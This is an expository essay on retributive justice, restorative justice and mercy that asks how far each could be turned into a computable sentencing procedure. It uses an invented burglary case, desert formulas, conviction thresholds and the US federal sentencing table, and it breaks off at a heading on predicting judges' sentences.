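# Retributive justice, restorative justice and mercy, and how much of each a machine could model

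## Three accounts of justice and what it means to model one

Retributive justice, restorative justice and mercy are three ways of responding to a person who has done wrong. Retributive justice gives wrongdoers the punishment they deserve. Restorative justice brings them together with the people they harmed to decide how to repair the harm. Mercy gives them less punishment than they deserve. Modeling one of them means finding a procedure a computer can carry out that takes the facts of a case and returns a response, such as a prison term or a sum of money.

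The *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century Roman law book, defines justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes this as the most plausible core of the idea, but adds that it is quite abstract until somebody specifies what is due. People disagree about what is due after a crime.

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Mara, who is 22, breaks into her neighbour Tom's flat while he is away. She takes a laptop worth $600 and his late father's watch, worth $300, and sells both. The watch cannot be recovered. Mara admits the burglary. She has one earlier conviction, for theft, and the court fined her for it. She is the only carer of her 12-year-old brother.

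### Retributive justice and its main rival

Desert is what a person ought to receive because of what he or she did, whatever good or harm giving it would bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* has everyday examples: a hard-working employee deserves a raise, a thief deserves prison. Retributive justice builds on desert, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) reduces it to three principles:

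1. People who culpably commit certain wrongs, above all serious crimes, morally deserve punishment in proportion to what they did.
2. It is right, or good in itself, for a legitimate punisher to impose that punishment, whatever else comes of it.
3. Nobody may punish a person who does not deserve it, or go beyond what is in proportion to the wrong.

The word "culpably" excludes people who have a good excuse. Someone who takes another person's computer in the honest and reasonable belief that it is his own has not acted culpably, and neither has someone who takes it because another person has threatened to break his child's legs. So a retributivist would ask whether Mara knew what she was doing, whether anyone forced her, and how serious it is to burgle a home. Nothing in her story excuses her. A retributivist judge would therefore sentence her in proportion to the burglary, even if he were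 certain that she would never steal again. Retributivists disagree about whether remorse after the act changes what a person deserves, so it is less clear whether her confession should lower the sentence.

They also disagree about whether desert is a reason to punish. A positive retributivist thinks the court should punish Mara because she deserves it. A negative retributivist thinks her wrongdoing only makes punishment permissible, up to a proportionate limit, and that the reason to punish her must come from somewhere else, usually from the crimes that punishment prevents. If a judge knew that no sentence would prevent anything, only the positive retributivist would still have a reason to punish Mara. But even Michael Moore, the legal philosopher whose version of positive retributivism is the best known, accepts that other goods can outweigh the good of punishing a minor wrong.

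The central difficulty for negative retributivism is that it uses desert to set the upper limit on punishment but denies that desert gives a reason to punish. If Mara deserves punishment up to that limit, there is already a reason to punish her, because deserving something implies a reason to receive it. Defenders can claim instead that Mara has forfeited her right not to suffer proportionate punishment. This removes the contradiction but leaves the limit in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2020 text) raises the worry that forfeiture alone would limit punishment only by balancing Mara's claims against the needs of the public, so the gravity of the burglary would no longer count.

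The main rival of retributivism is consequentialism, which justifies punishment as a way to prevent crime. On this view, punishment is justified only if its benefits outweigh its costs and nothing less burdensome would achieve them. Punishment can prevent crime by deterring people, locking them up where they cannot offend, or reforming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) includes the burdens on the families and dependants of those punished among the costs. A consequentialist judge would want to know how likely Mara is to burgle again, whether prison would make that more or less likely, whether her sentence would deter others, and what would become of her brother. The judge might well put Mara on probation.

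A thought experiment that goes back to Moore shows where the two views differ. A judge has to sentence a man for rape, but illness has left the man unable to commit violent crimes, and he has enough money to live on. The judge could let him live on a tropical island of his choice, provided he is regularly filmed in prison clothes so that the public believes he is suffering. If nobody ever finds out, the island deters as well as a prison would. Many people still think the sentence would be unjust, and consequentialists have trouble explaining why. They have even more trouble with the reverse case, in which punishing somebody known to be innocent would prevent much crime. Some answer that such cases almost never arise, and that officials will do best to treat punishing the innocent as simply wrong. Critics reply that this makes the wrongness of punishing the innocent depend on its effects.

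None of this proves retributivism right. The intuition about the island may come from a desire for revenge, and T. M. Scanlon calls the idea that a person's suffering could be good in itself "morally repugnant". The two views also differ in a practical way for anyone building a model, because later events can show whether a forecast that Mara will burgle again was correct, but not whether she deserved six months.

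### Restorative justice and mercy

Restorative justice is a response to wrongdoing in which those affected decide together how to acknowledge and repair the harm. A United Nations handbook, as summarised by the US Office of Justice Programs, defines a restorative process as one in which the victim, the offender and others affected take an active part, generally with a facilitator. It defines a restorative outcome as the agreement they reach. The European Forum for Restorative Justice (2020), in its brief on the handbook's second edition, stresses that they take part voluntarily and that the harm to the victim matters more than the breach of the law. McCarty, in *Restorative Justice*, describes an early case from Elmira, Ontario, where two drunken teenagers vandalised twenty-two properties in 1974. The teenagers went from door to door, listened to the owners, apologised, and paid the costs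 that insurance did not cover. In Mara's case, someone would ask Tom what he lost and what he needs, and offer him and Mara a meeting. She might agree to pay him back in instalments and to tell him where she sold the watch. The definition specifies who decides and how, but leaves the content of the agreement largely to them.

Many advocates present restoration as the opposite of retribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal punishment reports the objection that this is a false dichotomy. Applied to Mara's case, the objection is that she wronged Tom as well as causing a loss, so a repair that ignored the wrong would be incomplete. If repairing a wrong takes a burdensome apology, restoration begins to resemble some forms of punishment, though less so when the apology is voluntary, as restorative programmes intend.

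Mercy is leniency, out of concern for the wrongdoer, towards someone who has no claim to it. *Mercy in Context*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, adapts an example from the philosopher Antony Duff. Fred discovers that his friend and business partner George has been embezzling money. He goes to confront George and finds him in tears because his husband has just died in an accident. A decent friend would forget the money, at least for that day. A criminal court would find the death irrelevant to George's guilt and sentence, and George could only beg for leniency. A merciful judge would look at Mara's life with the concern of a decent friend, including the strain of raising a child at 22, and might give her a lighter sentence or none. But if the law already listed the care of a child as a ground for a lower sentence, Mara would have a claim to the reduction, so granting it would not be mercy.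 Jeffrie Murphy has condemned mercy as a vice, while Martha Nussbaum values the attention it requires to a person's whole life. The puzzle underlying their disagreement is how a judge can give less punishment than justice demands without being unjust.

What Mara deserves is also separate from whether she is treated fairly compared with other people. *Distributive Justice*, a philosophical text, distinguishes getting all that one is due from getting the same proportion of it as everyone else. Suppose Mara deserves six months and another burglar, Leo, deserves twelve. A court that gives Mara three months and Leo six has treated them evenly, but neither has received what they deserve. A court that gives them six months each has given Mara exactly what she deserves, but she may still complain that Leo got only half of what he deserves.

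### Objectives, constraints and learning from examples

A program that chooses between options needs a way to rank them. An objective is a quantity that the program makes as large or as small as it can, as a route planner does with travel time. A constraint is a limit that it may not cross while doing so, such as a rule against toll roads. A gain in one part of an objective can make up for a loss in another, but no gain makes up for crossing a constraint, so the planner must avoid toll roads however much time they would save.

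The theories of punishment differ in this way. Suppose a court can choose among four sentences, Mara deserves six months, and someone has estimated the net benefit of each sentence, meaning the crime it prevents minus all its costs, including those to her brother. The figures are invented.

| Sentence | Net benefit | Distance from the deserved six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| 3 months | 4 | 3 |
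| 6 months | 3 | 0 |
| 12 months | 7 | 6 |

A program that only maximizes net benefit picks a twelve-month sentence for Mara, twice what she deserves. Negative retributivism adds the constraint that the sentence may not exceed six months, so the program picks three months, the most beneficial sentence still allowed. Positive retributivism changes the objective to minimizing the distance from the deserved sentence, so the program picks six months.

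That last version is still too crude. It ranks twelve months and no punishment as equally bad because both differ from the deserved sentence by six months, and most retributivists would disagree. Punishing Mara too much wrongs her, whereas, according to the 2020 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, too light a sentence does not seem to wrong anyone in particular. A more faithful program would use desert twice, in an objective that counts each month short of six as a loss and in a constraint that rules out any sentence longer than six.

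Even this assumes that deserved punishment is a good, and that more of it is better. The second retributive principle now reads "morally right or intrinsically good", where the 2020 text had only the good. The addition of "morally right" matters to a programmer. If deserved punishment is a good that can be added up across cases, a prosecutor could produce more of it by letting Mara go in exchange for evidence against two worse burglars. But if punishment is a duty owed in each case, the larger total does not settle whether the prosecutor should let Mara go.

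Often nobody can state the rule, but a program can learn from records of people applying it. It might be given the files of 10,000 burglary cases, each listing the value of the stolen goods, the number of earlier convictions and the sentence. It starts with a guess, such as two months, plus one month for every $1,000 taken, plus one month for each earlier conviction. For Mara, that comes to 2 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.9 months. The program compares its results with the judges' sentences, adjusts the three numbers slightly to reduce the total error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and reason in writing. It learns by the same kind of adjustment, but with vastly more numbers.

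Such a program learns what judges did. If they were too harsh on burglars, the program will be too. If the files never recorded whether a defendant had a child to look after, Mara's brother cannot affect the result.

### Three questions to ask of each element

Each of the three accounts has several parts, such as a deserved amount of punishment, a repayment, an apology or a reduced sentence. A computer may handle one part and fail at another, so it makes sense to ask the same three questions about each part. Can anyone observe its inputs? Can anyone write down its rule, or can a program learn it? Is the right output enough, or does its worth depend on who gives it and why?

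Retribution is hard to model because of its inputs, since a standard objection to it is that people know too little about what makes a particular offender culpable. The output may also be a problem. Some retributivists hold that a wrongdoer deserves a burden imposed by someone in the right position to impose it, presumably for the right reasons. On that view, Tom could not give Mara what she deserves by locking her in his cellar for six months.

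Repaying the $900 is an easy element to model. It belongs to corrective justice, which requires a wrongdoer to put the victim back where he would have been without the wrong, even if she ends up worse off than when she started. Mara owes Tom $900 even if a buyer gave her only $200 for the laptop and the watch. Working out the balance takes two prices, a record of payments and subtraction, so after four instalments of $50 she owes $700. The money has to come from Mara, because the duty is hers and a rich stranger cannot take it over, but it makes no difference whether a clerk or a computer does the calculation. The sum includes only $300 for the watch that Tom's father wore, which is the price of a similar one. And on the account of punishment that Daniel McDermott defends, Mara would still owe Tom a moral debt after repaying all the money.

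Forgiving is hard on all three counts. Tom may want to know whether Mara is sorry, but he can judge only by her words and conduct, and she could fake both. No rule determines when he must forgive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice, people demand justice but beg for forgiveness. A program could learn from past cases to predict, perhaps very accurately, which burglary victims will forgive. But even if it correctly predicts that Tom will forgive Mara next spring, she is not forgiven until he does so, and the court's computer cannot forgive her on his behalf.

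## How much punishment a wrong deserves

A retributivist judge has to get from the facts of a crime to an amount of punishment. The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a formula for this in 1981, which Dominiak (2023), in *Is the Rothbardian Theory of Punishment Retributive?*, quotes:

deserved punishment = r × H

H is the magnitude of the wrong, and r is the person's degree of responsibility for it, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

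Multiplying the two fits what retributivists generally believe. Kelly (2012) explains in *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice* that they treat the wrongness of an act and the ill will behind it as separate, and think a person deserves punishment only when both are present. Similarly, a product is zero whenever either factor is zero. A man who takes somebody else's computer thinking it is his own has r = 0, so he deserves no punishment, however much the computer cost.

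### The formula applied to a burglary

Suppose that burgling a home has an H of 10. The units are arbitrary, and converting them into months of prison is a separate problem. Nobody forced Mara, and she knew what she was doing, so her r is 1. Suppose she also had an accomplice, Nico, who kept watch on the stairs because his brother had threatened to throw him out of the house if he refused. That pressure reduces his responsibility without removing it, so his r might be 0.4. In a third case, Tom's lock holds and Mara goes home with nothing.

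| Case | r | H | r × H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara burgles the flat | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Nico keeps watch under threat | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| The lock holds, and H measures what Mara tried to do | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The lock holds, and H measures the harm she did | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The multiplication is easy, but almost all the important decisions come before it. Somebody had to decide that Nico's H is the whole burglary rather than his small part in it, that his brother's threat is worth 0.6, and whether a failed burglary is as great a wrong as a successful one.

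The formula also needs more than a ranking of crimes. Suppose a shoplifter is fully responsible for a theft with an H of 3. If burglary has an H of 10, Nico deserves 4 and the shoplifter 3. If burglary has an H of 6, Nico deserves only 2.4, less than the shoplifter. Burglary ranks above shoplifting in both cases, so the ranking does not determine whether Nico or the shoplifter deserves more.

Some theories would define H as something easier to measure. According to one, a criminal gains an unfair advantage over people who obey the law, and punishment takes it away. H is then the size of the gain, which for Mara is the $200 or so that a buyer gave her. Mackie points out in *Retributivism* that, on this view, a businessman who speeds to reach a meeting and wins a $100,000 contract there should be fined $100,000, while a man who murders someone for $1 should be fined $1. The view also implies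 that failed attempts should go unpunished.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard proposed that a thief should return what he took and then pay the victim the same amount again, so that he loses as much as he took. Mara would owe Tom $1,800, plus something for any fear she caused him. Few theories of punishment are easier to compute, but Rothbard treats the sum as a maximum and lets the victim waive all of it. Dominiak concludes that the theory is not retributive, because Mara's punishment would depend on what Tom wants as well as on what she deserves.

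H may also depend partly on how widespread a type of crime is. Kelly argues that the gravity of a crime does, because punishment uses collective resources and has to reflect collective priorities. If burglaries in Mara's town tripled, the court might have good reason to treat hers as more serious, even though her act would be the same. Kelly takes this as evidence that sentences do not and should not follow individual desert. A retributivist could reply that the extra punishment is undeserved. Kelly also thinks that a state which tolerates serious social injustice loses some of its standing to condemn offenders as deserving punishment, and r × H has no term for that standing.

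According to *Nozick's Revenge* (2009), Nozick saw punishment as symbolic and thought it mattered what the offender made of it, so even a sentence of exactly the right size would partly fail if Mara put it down to bad luck. In *Anarchy, state, and utopia* (1974), he had also raised a dilemma about matching punishment to crime: a punishment that falls short of the wrong does not fully repay it, and one that matches the wrong is unjustified. A formula for the amount does not resolve this, because it leaves open why anyone may impose that amount.

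### Kagan's graphs

Courts often punish more or less than a person deserves, and r × H does not show how bad a small or large error is. The philosopher Shelly Kagan addresses that question in *The Geometry of Desert* (2012). The horizontal axis of his basic graph is a person's well-being, and the vertical axis is how good or bad it is, from the point of view of desert, for her to have that much. The line peaks where she fares exactly as well as she deserves and falls on both sides, so Kagan calls it a mountain. A more virtuous person's peak is further to the right.

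Let x be how well someone fares and d how well she deserves to fare. The simplest mountain, with its peak set at zero, is

value = −|x − d|

so that each unit of distance from the peak costs the same. Kagan also considers mountains whose sides flatten towards the top. An example is value = −(x − d)², where large misses cost disproportionately more.

The shape of the slopes matters when there isn't enough well-being to give everyone what they deserve. Skow (2014), discussing the book, asks what to do if you can give only one of two people what they deserve. In a simpler case, you have one unit of well-being to give to either a woman who is six units below her peak or a man who is one unit below his. On straight slopes it makes no difference who gets it, because the value rises by 1 either way. On the curved slopes, helping the woman raises the value by 36 − 25 = 11 and helping the man raises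 it by 1, so she should get it.

Kagan also favours a view on which the steeper side of the mountain depends on the person's character. For the very virtuous, it is worse to be worse off than they deserve. For the very vicious, it is worse to be better off than they deserve, and suffering more than they deserve is hardly bad at all. Most retributivists would find that last claim hard to accept, since they regard too much punishment as worse than too little. Kagan could say that they are reacting to the badness of suffering itself, which his graphs deliberately leave out. A programmer who copied the graphs would then have to account for that badness separately.

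The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* objects that people typically deserve something within a range, which points and lines hide. This seems fairly easy to fix, since a program could score every sentence between four and eight months as equally good and lower the score only outside that range. Another, deeper objection is that Kagan adds up a person's virtues and vices, so someone who has been extremely cruel and extremely generous can have the same peak as someone who has been neither. Tom might reasonably think that Mara's kindness to other people does not cancel what she did to him.

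### Desert as an objective or a constraint

Mackie refines the division between positive and negative retributivism by separating the claim that courts must not punish the innocent, or punish anyone too much, from the claim that they may punish the guilty. In a program, "must not" removes options and "may" leaves the others available. Only the positive retributivist's claim that courts ought to punish the guilty provides a basis for ranking one remaining option above another.

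Mackie finds the last claim, that the guilty should be punished, much harder to explain than the others. Individual rights readily explain why nobody may punish the innocent, but they give no reason to punish the guilty. People often say that punishment repays a criminal's debt to society. Mackie replies that if Jones owes Smith $10, throwing $10 away hurts Jones as much as handing it to Smith, but it doesn't repay the debt. This is one reason why desert has wider support as a limit on punishment than as an aim of it.

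Anyone who does want the objective has to give it a weight. In the earlier choice among four sentences, Mara's six-month limit leaves no punishment, three months and six months, with net benefits of 0, 4 and 3. Let w be the amount of benefit the court would give up to bring her sentence one month closer to what she deserves. Then

score = net benefit − w × months short of six

Imposing no punishment scores −6w, a three-month sentence scores 4 − 3w, and a six-month sentence scores 3. The six-month sentence scores highest when w is greater than one third.

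In *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, Rosebury sets out the range of views about this weight. At one extreme, no amount of happiness could justify giving up justice. Kant seems to have thought so, since he wrote that even if the people of an island decided to break up their society and leave, they should first execute the last murderer in its prison. At the other extreme, justice matters only when the options produce equal happiness. Mara would then serve three months, and Rosebury observes that anyone who holds this view concedes nearly everything to the utilitarians. Almost all modern retributivists have to be somewhere in between. But it is hard to see what evidence could decide between a w of 0.2, which would give Mara three months, and a w of 0.5, which would give her six.

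### Maximizing deserved suffering

An objective gives a program a reason to change the world so that its score goes up. Desert works badly as an objective because the score can go up when a person comes to deserve less. For example, a woman who has done nothing wrong but is ill might be five units below the well-being she deserves. Curing her would close the gap, but so would her committing a crime bad enough to lower what she deserves by five units.

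The legal philosopher Victor Tadros raised a similar worry about the claim that deserved suffering is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual answer is that the badness of the crime outweighs any gain and that the crime remains forbidden anyway. This answer is reasonable, but it adds two further rules and still implies that something of value happened when the sick woman turned to crime.

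A program that added up the good of every deserved punishment could raise its total by leaving doors unlocked for burglars it was sure to catch, unless it counted the harm of each burglary as greater than the good of punishing it.

The horizontal axis is also a problem because it measures well-being, so a court that used it would have to consider how Mara's whole life was going. If the strain of bringing up her brother had already put her below the well-being she deserves, the program would not punish her. It would give a longer sentence to a burglar who had just won the lottery. A long record of good deeds might even exempt someone from punishment for a later burglary, so that people could, in Larry Alexander's phrase, "earn the ability to commit misdeeds with impunity".

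A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a historical counterexample to Kagan's mountain shape. After the Second World War, West German courts gave very lenient sentences to some people who were deeply guilty of war crimes. On Kagan's graph, each of those sentences was better than no punishment because it brought the person closer to his peak. The reviewer doubts this, because a token sentence can make the matter seem settled and make it easier for the criminal to live with what he did, so it may be worse than none in terms of desert itself. On that view, the graph would have to fall between no punishment and a token sentence before rising toward the peak.

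Many retributivists would say that this misunderstands them. If a wrongdoer deserves punishment from somebody with the right to impose it, suffering from illness or a hard life does not count towards that punishment. The right to punish has to be justified separately, because desert can make an outcome better without giving anyone permission to bring it about. The legal scholar David Dolinko illustrates this with a father who leaves almost everything to his worthless son and a pittance to his loving one. The loving son may well deserve half, but that does not entitle anybody to take it from his brother.

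In the strictest version of retributive justice, which Rosebury describes but does not defend, justice is a feature of the act of punishing, not a result that punishment produces. An authorised judge acts rightly by responding to the offence with the right intention, whatever the consequences. A program built on this view would apply a rule to each case without adding up how much deserved punishment it had delivered, so it would gain nothing by allowing more crimes in order to punish them.

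I find no reason in this reply to abandon r × H, which can guide a judge without being something to maximize.

But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most retributivists accept the prosecutor's bargain of sparing one guilty person to punish two others, which is hard to justify without counting how many are punished. Rosebury also suspects that the distinction may fail, because it is difficult to describe what a judge intends without mentioning the state of affairs she intends to bring about.

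### Doubt about guilt

Mara confessed. Suppose instead that she denies the burglary, and that the main evidence is a shop assistant who thinks he recognises her as the woman who sold him Tom's laptop. Let p be the probability that she is guilty. Count acquitting a guilty person as a loss of 1 and convicting an innocent one as a loss of k. If the court acquits her, the expected loss is p. If it convicts her, the expected loss is (1 − p) × k. Convicting has the smaller expected loss when

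(1 − p) × k < p, which is the same as p > k/(k + 1)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read that as k = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. With k = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with k = 100 it is about 0.99. If the evidence against Mara comes to 0.85, a court that sets k at 5 will convict her, but one that sets it at 10 will not.

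Many retributivists reject this way of setting the standard because it lets enough correct convictions outweigh the conviction of an innocent person. Of the people a court convicts exactly at the threshold of 10/11, one in eleven is innocent. Retributivists cannot express their ban on punishing the innocent by making k infinite, because the threshold would then be 1 and no court could convict anyone.

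Retributivists can say that the prohibition on punishing the innocent has to guide people who do not know everything. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that meets the right standard of proof acts permissibly even if the defendant later turns out to be innocent, although it has still wronged her. The standard is then part of the rule and is not derived from a sum of losses. This leaves open what the right standard is, and the philosopher Larry Laudan has questioned even proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court that uses any fixed standard below certainty also acts as if convicting an innocent person were k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, for some k. If it convicts at a 0.95 probability of guilt, k is 19. A retributivist can accept this arithmetic but deny that the ratio is the reason for the standard.

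The calculation is also suspect because it can require less evidence to convict more dangerous defendants. If the loss from acquitting a guilty person includes the crimes he may go on to commit, it will be larger for some defendants than for others. If wrongly acquitting a man would be four times as bad as wrongly acquitting Mara, and the loss from convicting an innocent person is still 10, his threshold is 10/(10 + 4), or about 0.71. With a 0.85 probability of guilt in each case, the court would convict him and acquit her, even though how dangerous he is has no bearing on whether he committed this burglary.

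Kagan's curved slopes produce an even stranger result if a program applies them to uncertain guilt. Suppose Mara deserves six months if she is guilty and nothing if she is innocent, and the probability that she is guilty is 0.6. The sentence that minimizes the expected squared distance from what she deserves is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months, which she doesn't deserve whether she is guilty or innocent.

### Harm and luck

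Whether a failed burglary deserves as much punishment as a successful one depends on whether H includes the harm that resulted. In *Harm Matters*, Lippke describes the standard test case. Two people each aim a rifle at someone and fire, intending to kill. One hits, and the other misses because the victim moves or a breeze carries the bullet wide. Both did the same thing with the same intention, but only one is legally a murderer. The legal scholar Zipursky points out that people also seem to deserve more blame because of things they did not control in the law of damages and in ordinary moral thinking, where the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous as moral luck.

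Kadish (1994), in *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw*, reports that nearly all Western legal systems reduce punishment when the intended harm does not occur, and that the practice appeals to both lawyers and lay people, but he thinks it is "not rationally supportable". Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan describe a criminal law without it. As Simons summarises their book in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, harm would never affect punishment, nobody would be liable before the last act that creates the risk, and people would answer only for risks they were aware of. Mara could stand at Tom's door with a crowbar, change her mind, and deserve no punishment. If she did everything she could to get at his belongings, she would deserve the same punishment whether or not the lock gave way.

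Mara took the watch from a drawer and did not know that it had belonged to Tom's father. If harm counts, she deserves more punishment than she would for taking an ordinary $300 watch, even though she could not have told the two apart. If only culpability counts, the court has to ask how far she realised that she might be taking something irreplaceable.

Defenders of the law's lighter sentences for failed attempts can reply that the law forbids killing or burgling, and that a person who tried and failed has done neither. Some also argue that a lighter sentence gives a shooter who misses a reason not to fire again. That may be true, but it concerns deterrence and doesn't settle what the shooter deserves.

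Removing luck makes a model harder to build because it takes away harm, the input that people can observe. The model could no longer use the losses Tom can list and would have to rely on what Mara foresaw, which nobody can look up.

### Intention

Courts infer intention from conduct. Mara waited until Tom was away, forced her way in and sold what she took, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three. Such evidence is usually enough to show that someone meant to steal, but it is much less useful for estimating a degree of responsibility, such as the 0.4 for Nico.

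*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) divides moral responsibility into causality, degree of blameworthiness and intention, and defines each mathematically. The definitions of blameworthiness and intention depend on a person's state of mind, which includes a probability for each possible outcome and a number for how much she values it. Given this information about Mara, a computer could calculate how much she is to blame.

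The paper acknowledges that people do not have complete sets of such probabilities and values. Mara may never have formed a view on whether the watch was an heirloom, so there may be no figure in her head for a court or a brain scanner to measure. The paper also keeps blameworthiness and intention separate because it is not clear how to combine them, whereas Nozick's r has to be a single number.

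### If nobody has free will

The objection from free will is that r is zero for everyone. People's choices come from their brains, and brains obey the laws of physics. If this means that nobody has the kind of freedom that desert requires, then Mara is no more responsible for the burglary than a falling tree is for the damage it does. Philosophers including Galen Strawson, Derk Pereboom and Neil Levy have argued that people lack that freedom.

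If they are right, r × H is always zero. A program that aims at deserved punishment would then never punish anyone. Neither would a program that uses desert only as an upper limit, because the limit would be zero however much crime a sentence might prevent. A similar point about desert in general appears in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews: if nobody can deserve worse treatment than others, it does not follow that we may treat people as we like, because treating anyone worse would be unjust.

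Even doubt about free will creates a problem for the conviction threshold. Suppose someone thinks it 80 per cent likely that people have the freedom that desert requires. Even with a confession and a film of the burglary, the probability that Mara deserves punishment is at most 0.8, below the 0.91 needed to convict. If the threshold applies to everything that desert depends on, the court must acquit her and every other defendant. To avoid this, a retributivist has to explain why the strict standard covers the facts of the burglary but not the philosophy behind the punishment.

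The main reply is that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have physical causes. On this view, someone deserves punishment for choosing wrongly if they can weigh reasons for and against an action and choose accordingly, as most adults can. This would also make r easier to estimate, because psychologists can study how well someone weighs reasons and how much a threat or an illness interferes. Critics answer that genes and upbringing produce this capacity, so the sense that Mara could deserve to suffer for using it badly is still an illusion.

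Some of the practice could survive without this kind of desert. A court could still tell Mara she had wronged Tom and require her to pay him back. It could also punish her on the grounds that the law had given fair warning and she could have avoided the penalty by not breaking in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this justification does not straightforwardly explain why punishment should be in proportion to the wrong. For example, a law that threatened every burglar with life imprisonment would also give fair warning.

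## From a ranking of crimes to a sentence

A judge may be certain that burgling a home is more serious than shoplifting and less serious than robbery, and still not know how many months to give Mara. The penal theorist Andreas von Hirsch distinguishes two demands. Ordinal proportionality requires that worse crimes get heavier sentences and that equally serious crimes get equally heavy ones. Cardinal proportionality concerns how severe each sentence is in itself. A sentence for burglary can be far too long even if every shoplifter gets less and every robber gets more.

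### Same ranking, different sentences

The sentences in these three scales are invented.

| Crime | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 1 week | 2 years | 1 week |
| Burglary of a home | 3 months | 8 years | 2 years |
| Robbery | 1 year | 12 years | 3 years |
| Murder | 5 years | 40 years | 5 years |

All three scales rank the crimes in the same order, but Mara gets three months on scale A, eight years on B and two years on C. Scale B starts and ends higher than A. Scale C starts and ends where A does and differs only in the spacing, so people who agreed on the sentences for shoplifting and murder could still choose sentences for burglary that differ by a factor of eight.

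Doubling every sentence on a scale keeps the crimes in the same order, and so does adding a year to each. A program that learnt only from people's judgments about which of two crimes is worse could therefore rank every crime correctly and still have no basis for choosing between scales that preserve that ranking. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg (2023) notes in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that the ranking rules out little. It permits 25 years for a minor theft, if worse crimes get more, and a $100 fine for murder, if every other crime is punished less severely.

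Some retributivists try to turn the ranking into amounts of punishment by listing all crimes in order of seriousness and all punishments in order of severity, then matching the worst crime to the severest punishment and the least serious crime to the mildest. The result depends on which punishments are on the list. Von Hirsch thinks that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes, and Mara would get a much shorter sentence under a list that stops there than under one that goes up to life.

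The middle of the scale also needs a rule. Suppose the four crimes in the table rise in equal steps from no prison for shoplifting to 60 months for murder. Burglary then gets 20 months. Adding kidnapping and rape between robbery and murder makes five steps instead of three, so burglary drops to 12 months, although nothing about burglary has changed.

### The federal sentencing table

American federal courts use a numerical scale. Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write guidelines for federal judges, and the first manual appeared in 1987. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) describes the guidelines as the starting point for every federal sentence and reports that 61,678 people were sentenced under them in fiscal year 2024.

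The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) has 43 rows, one for each offence level, and six columns, one for each category of criminal history. Nearly every cell contains a range of prison time in months. The calculation below assumes that Mara's burglary is a federal case, though it would ordinarily go to a state court.

1. The judge looks up the starting level for the type of crime. Take this to be 17 for burgling a home.
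2. Circumstances of the crime add levels. A burglar who causes a loss of $5,000 or less gets no increase, so Mara's $900 adds nothing.
3. Admitting guilt takes levels off. Take the reduction to be three, which brings her to level 14.
4. Earlier convictions earn points. Suppose that her fine for theft counts for one. People with no points or one point are in category I, the lowest.
5. Row 14 and column I meet at 15 to 21 months.

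If Mara had not admitted the burglary, she would have stayed at level 17, where the range is 24 to 30 months. Even with the admission, her range is well above the six months she deserved in the earlier examples. In her column of the table, no range above level 10 includes six months.

The level also affects whether she must go to prison. At level 14 in category I, the guidelines authorise only imprisonment. One level lower, the range is 12 to 18 months and the judge may split the sentence, with at least six months in prison and the rest in, for example, home detention. That difference could matter more to Mara's brother than the length of the sentence.

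The table also sets how far apart the sentences are. In the first column, the bottom of the range is 15 months at level 14, 33 at level 20, 63 at level 26, 121 at level 32 and 235 at level 38, so six more levels roughly double the sentence. A ranking of crimes could not have produced this pattern, and somebody ought to defend its consequences. For example, admitting guilt takes off three levels, which lowers the bottom of the range by 9 months for Mara and by 67 months for a person at level 38. Perhaps a confession to a very serious crime deserves seven times the reduction that hers does, but no reason is given in the table.

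Within each column of the table, sentences rise with the seriousness of the crime, but this doesn't always hold between columns. With 13 or more points for earlier convictions, Mara would face 37 to 46 months at level 14, while someone with no record who committed a much worse crime, at level 20, would face 33 to 41 months. A retributivist who thinks people have already been punished for their earlier crimes would call this a failure of ordinal proportionality, but one who thinks repeating a crime makes a person more culpable might accept it.

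Rules with fixed dollar amounts also need updating. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the burglary threshold from $5,000 to $7,000 without changing the table. The amendments are due to take effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervenes. A dollar in 2014 was worth $1.36 in 2025 money, and the Commission reasons that a given loss now reflects somewhat less harm and culpability. It also examined 298 adjustments for particular features of crimes and deleted 26 that no court had applied in five years.

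At first the ranges were binding. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory parts of the guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and since then the guidelines have been advisory. Judges must still calculate the range correctly and consider it, but they may sentence outside it. *Sentencing by Computer* (Bagaric and Wolf, 2018) reports that 46 per cent of federal sentences fell within the range in 2014 and 49 per cent in 2016.

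Until November 2025, a judge worked out the range, considered "departures" from it on grounds set out in the manual, and weighed the general factors that Congress lists in the sentencing statute. The Commission then removed departures. A judge can still give Mara less than 15 months because of her brother, but has to justify it under the statutory factors.

A computer could do the calculation today once someone had entered the facts. The statute then tells the judge to impose a sentence that is "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes of punishment, but it gives no formula for finding one. In 2016, judges imposed a sentence outside the range about half the time.

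### Predicting what judges would impose

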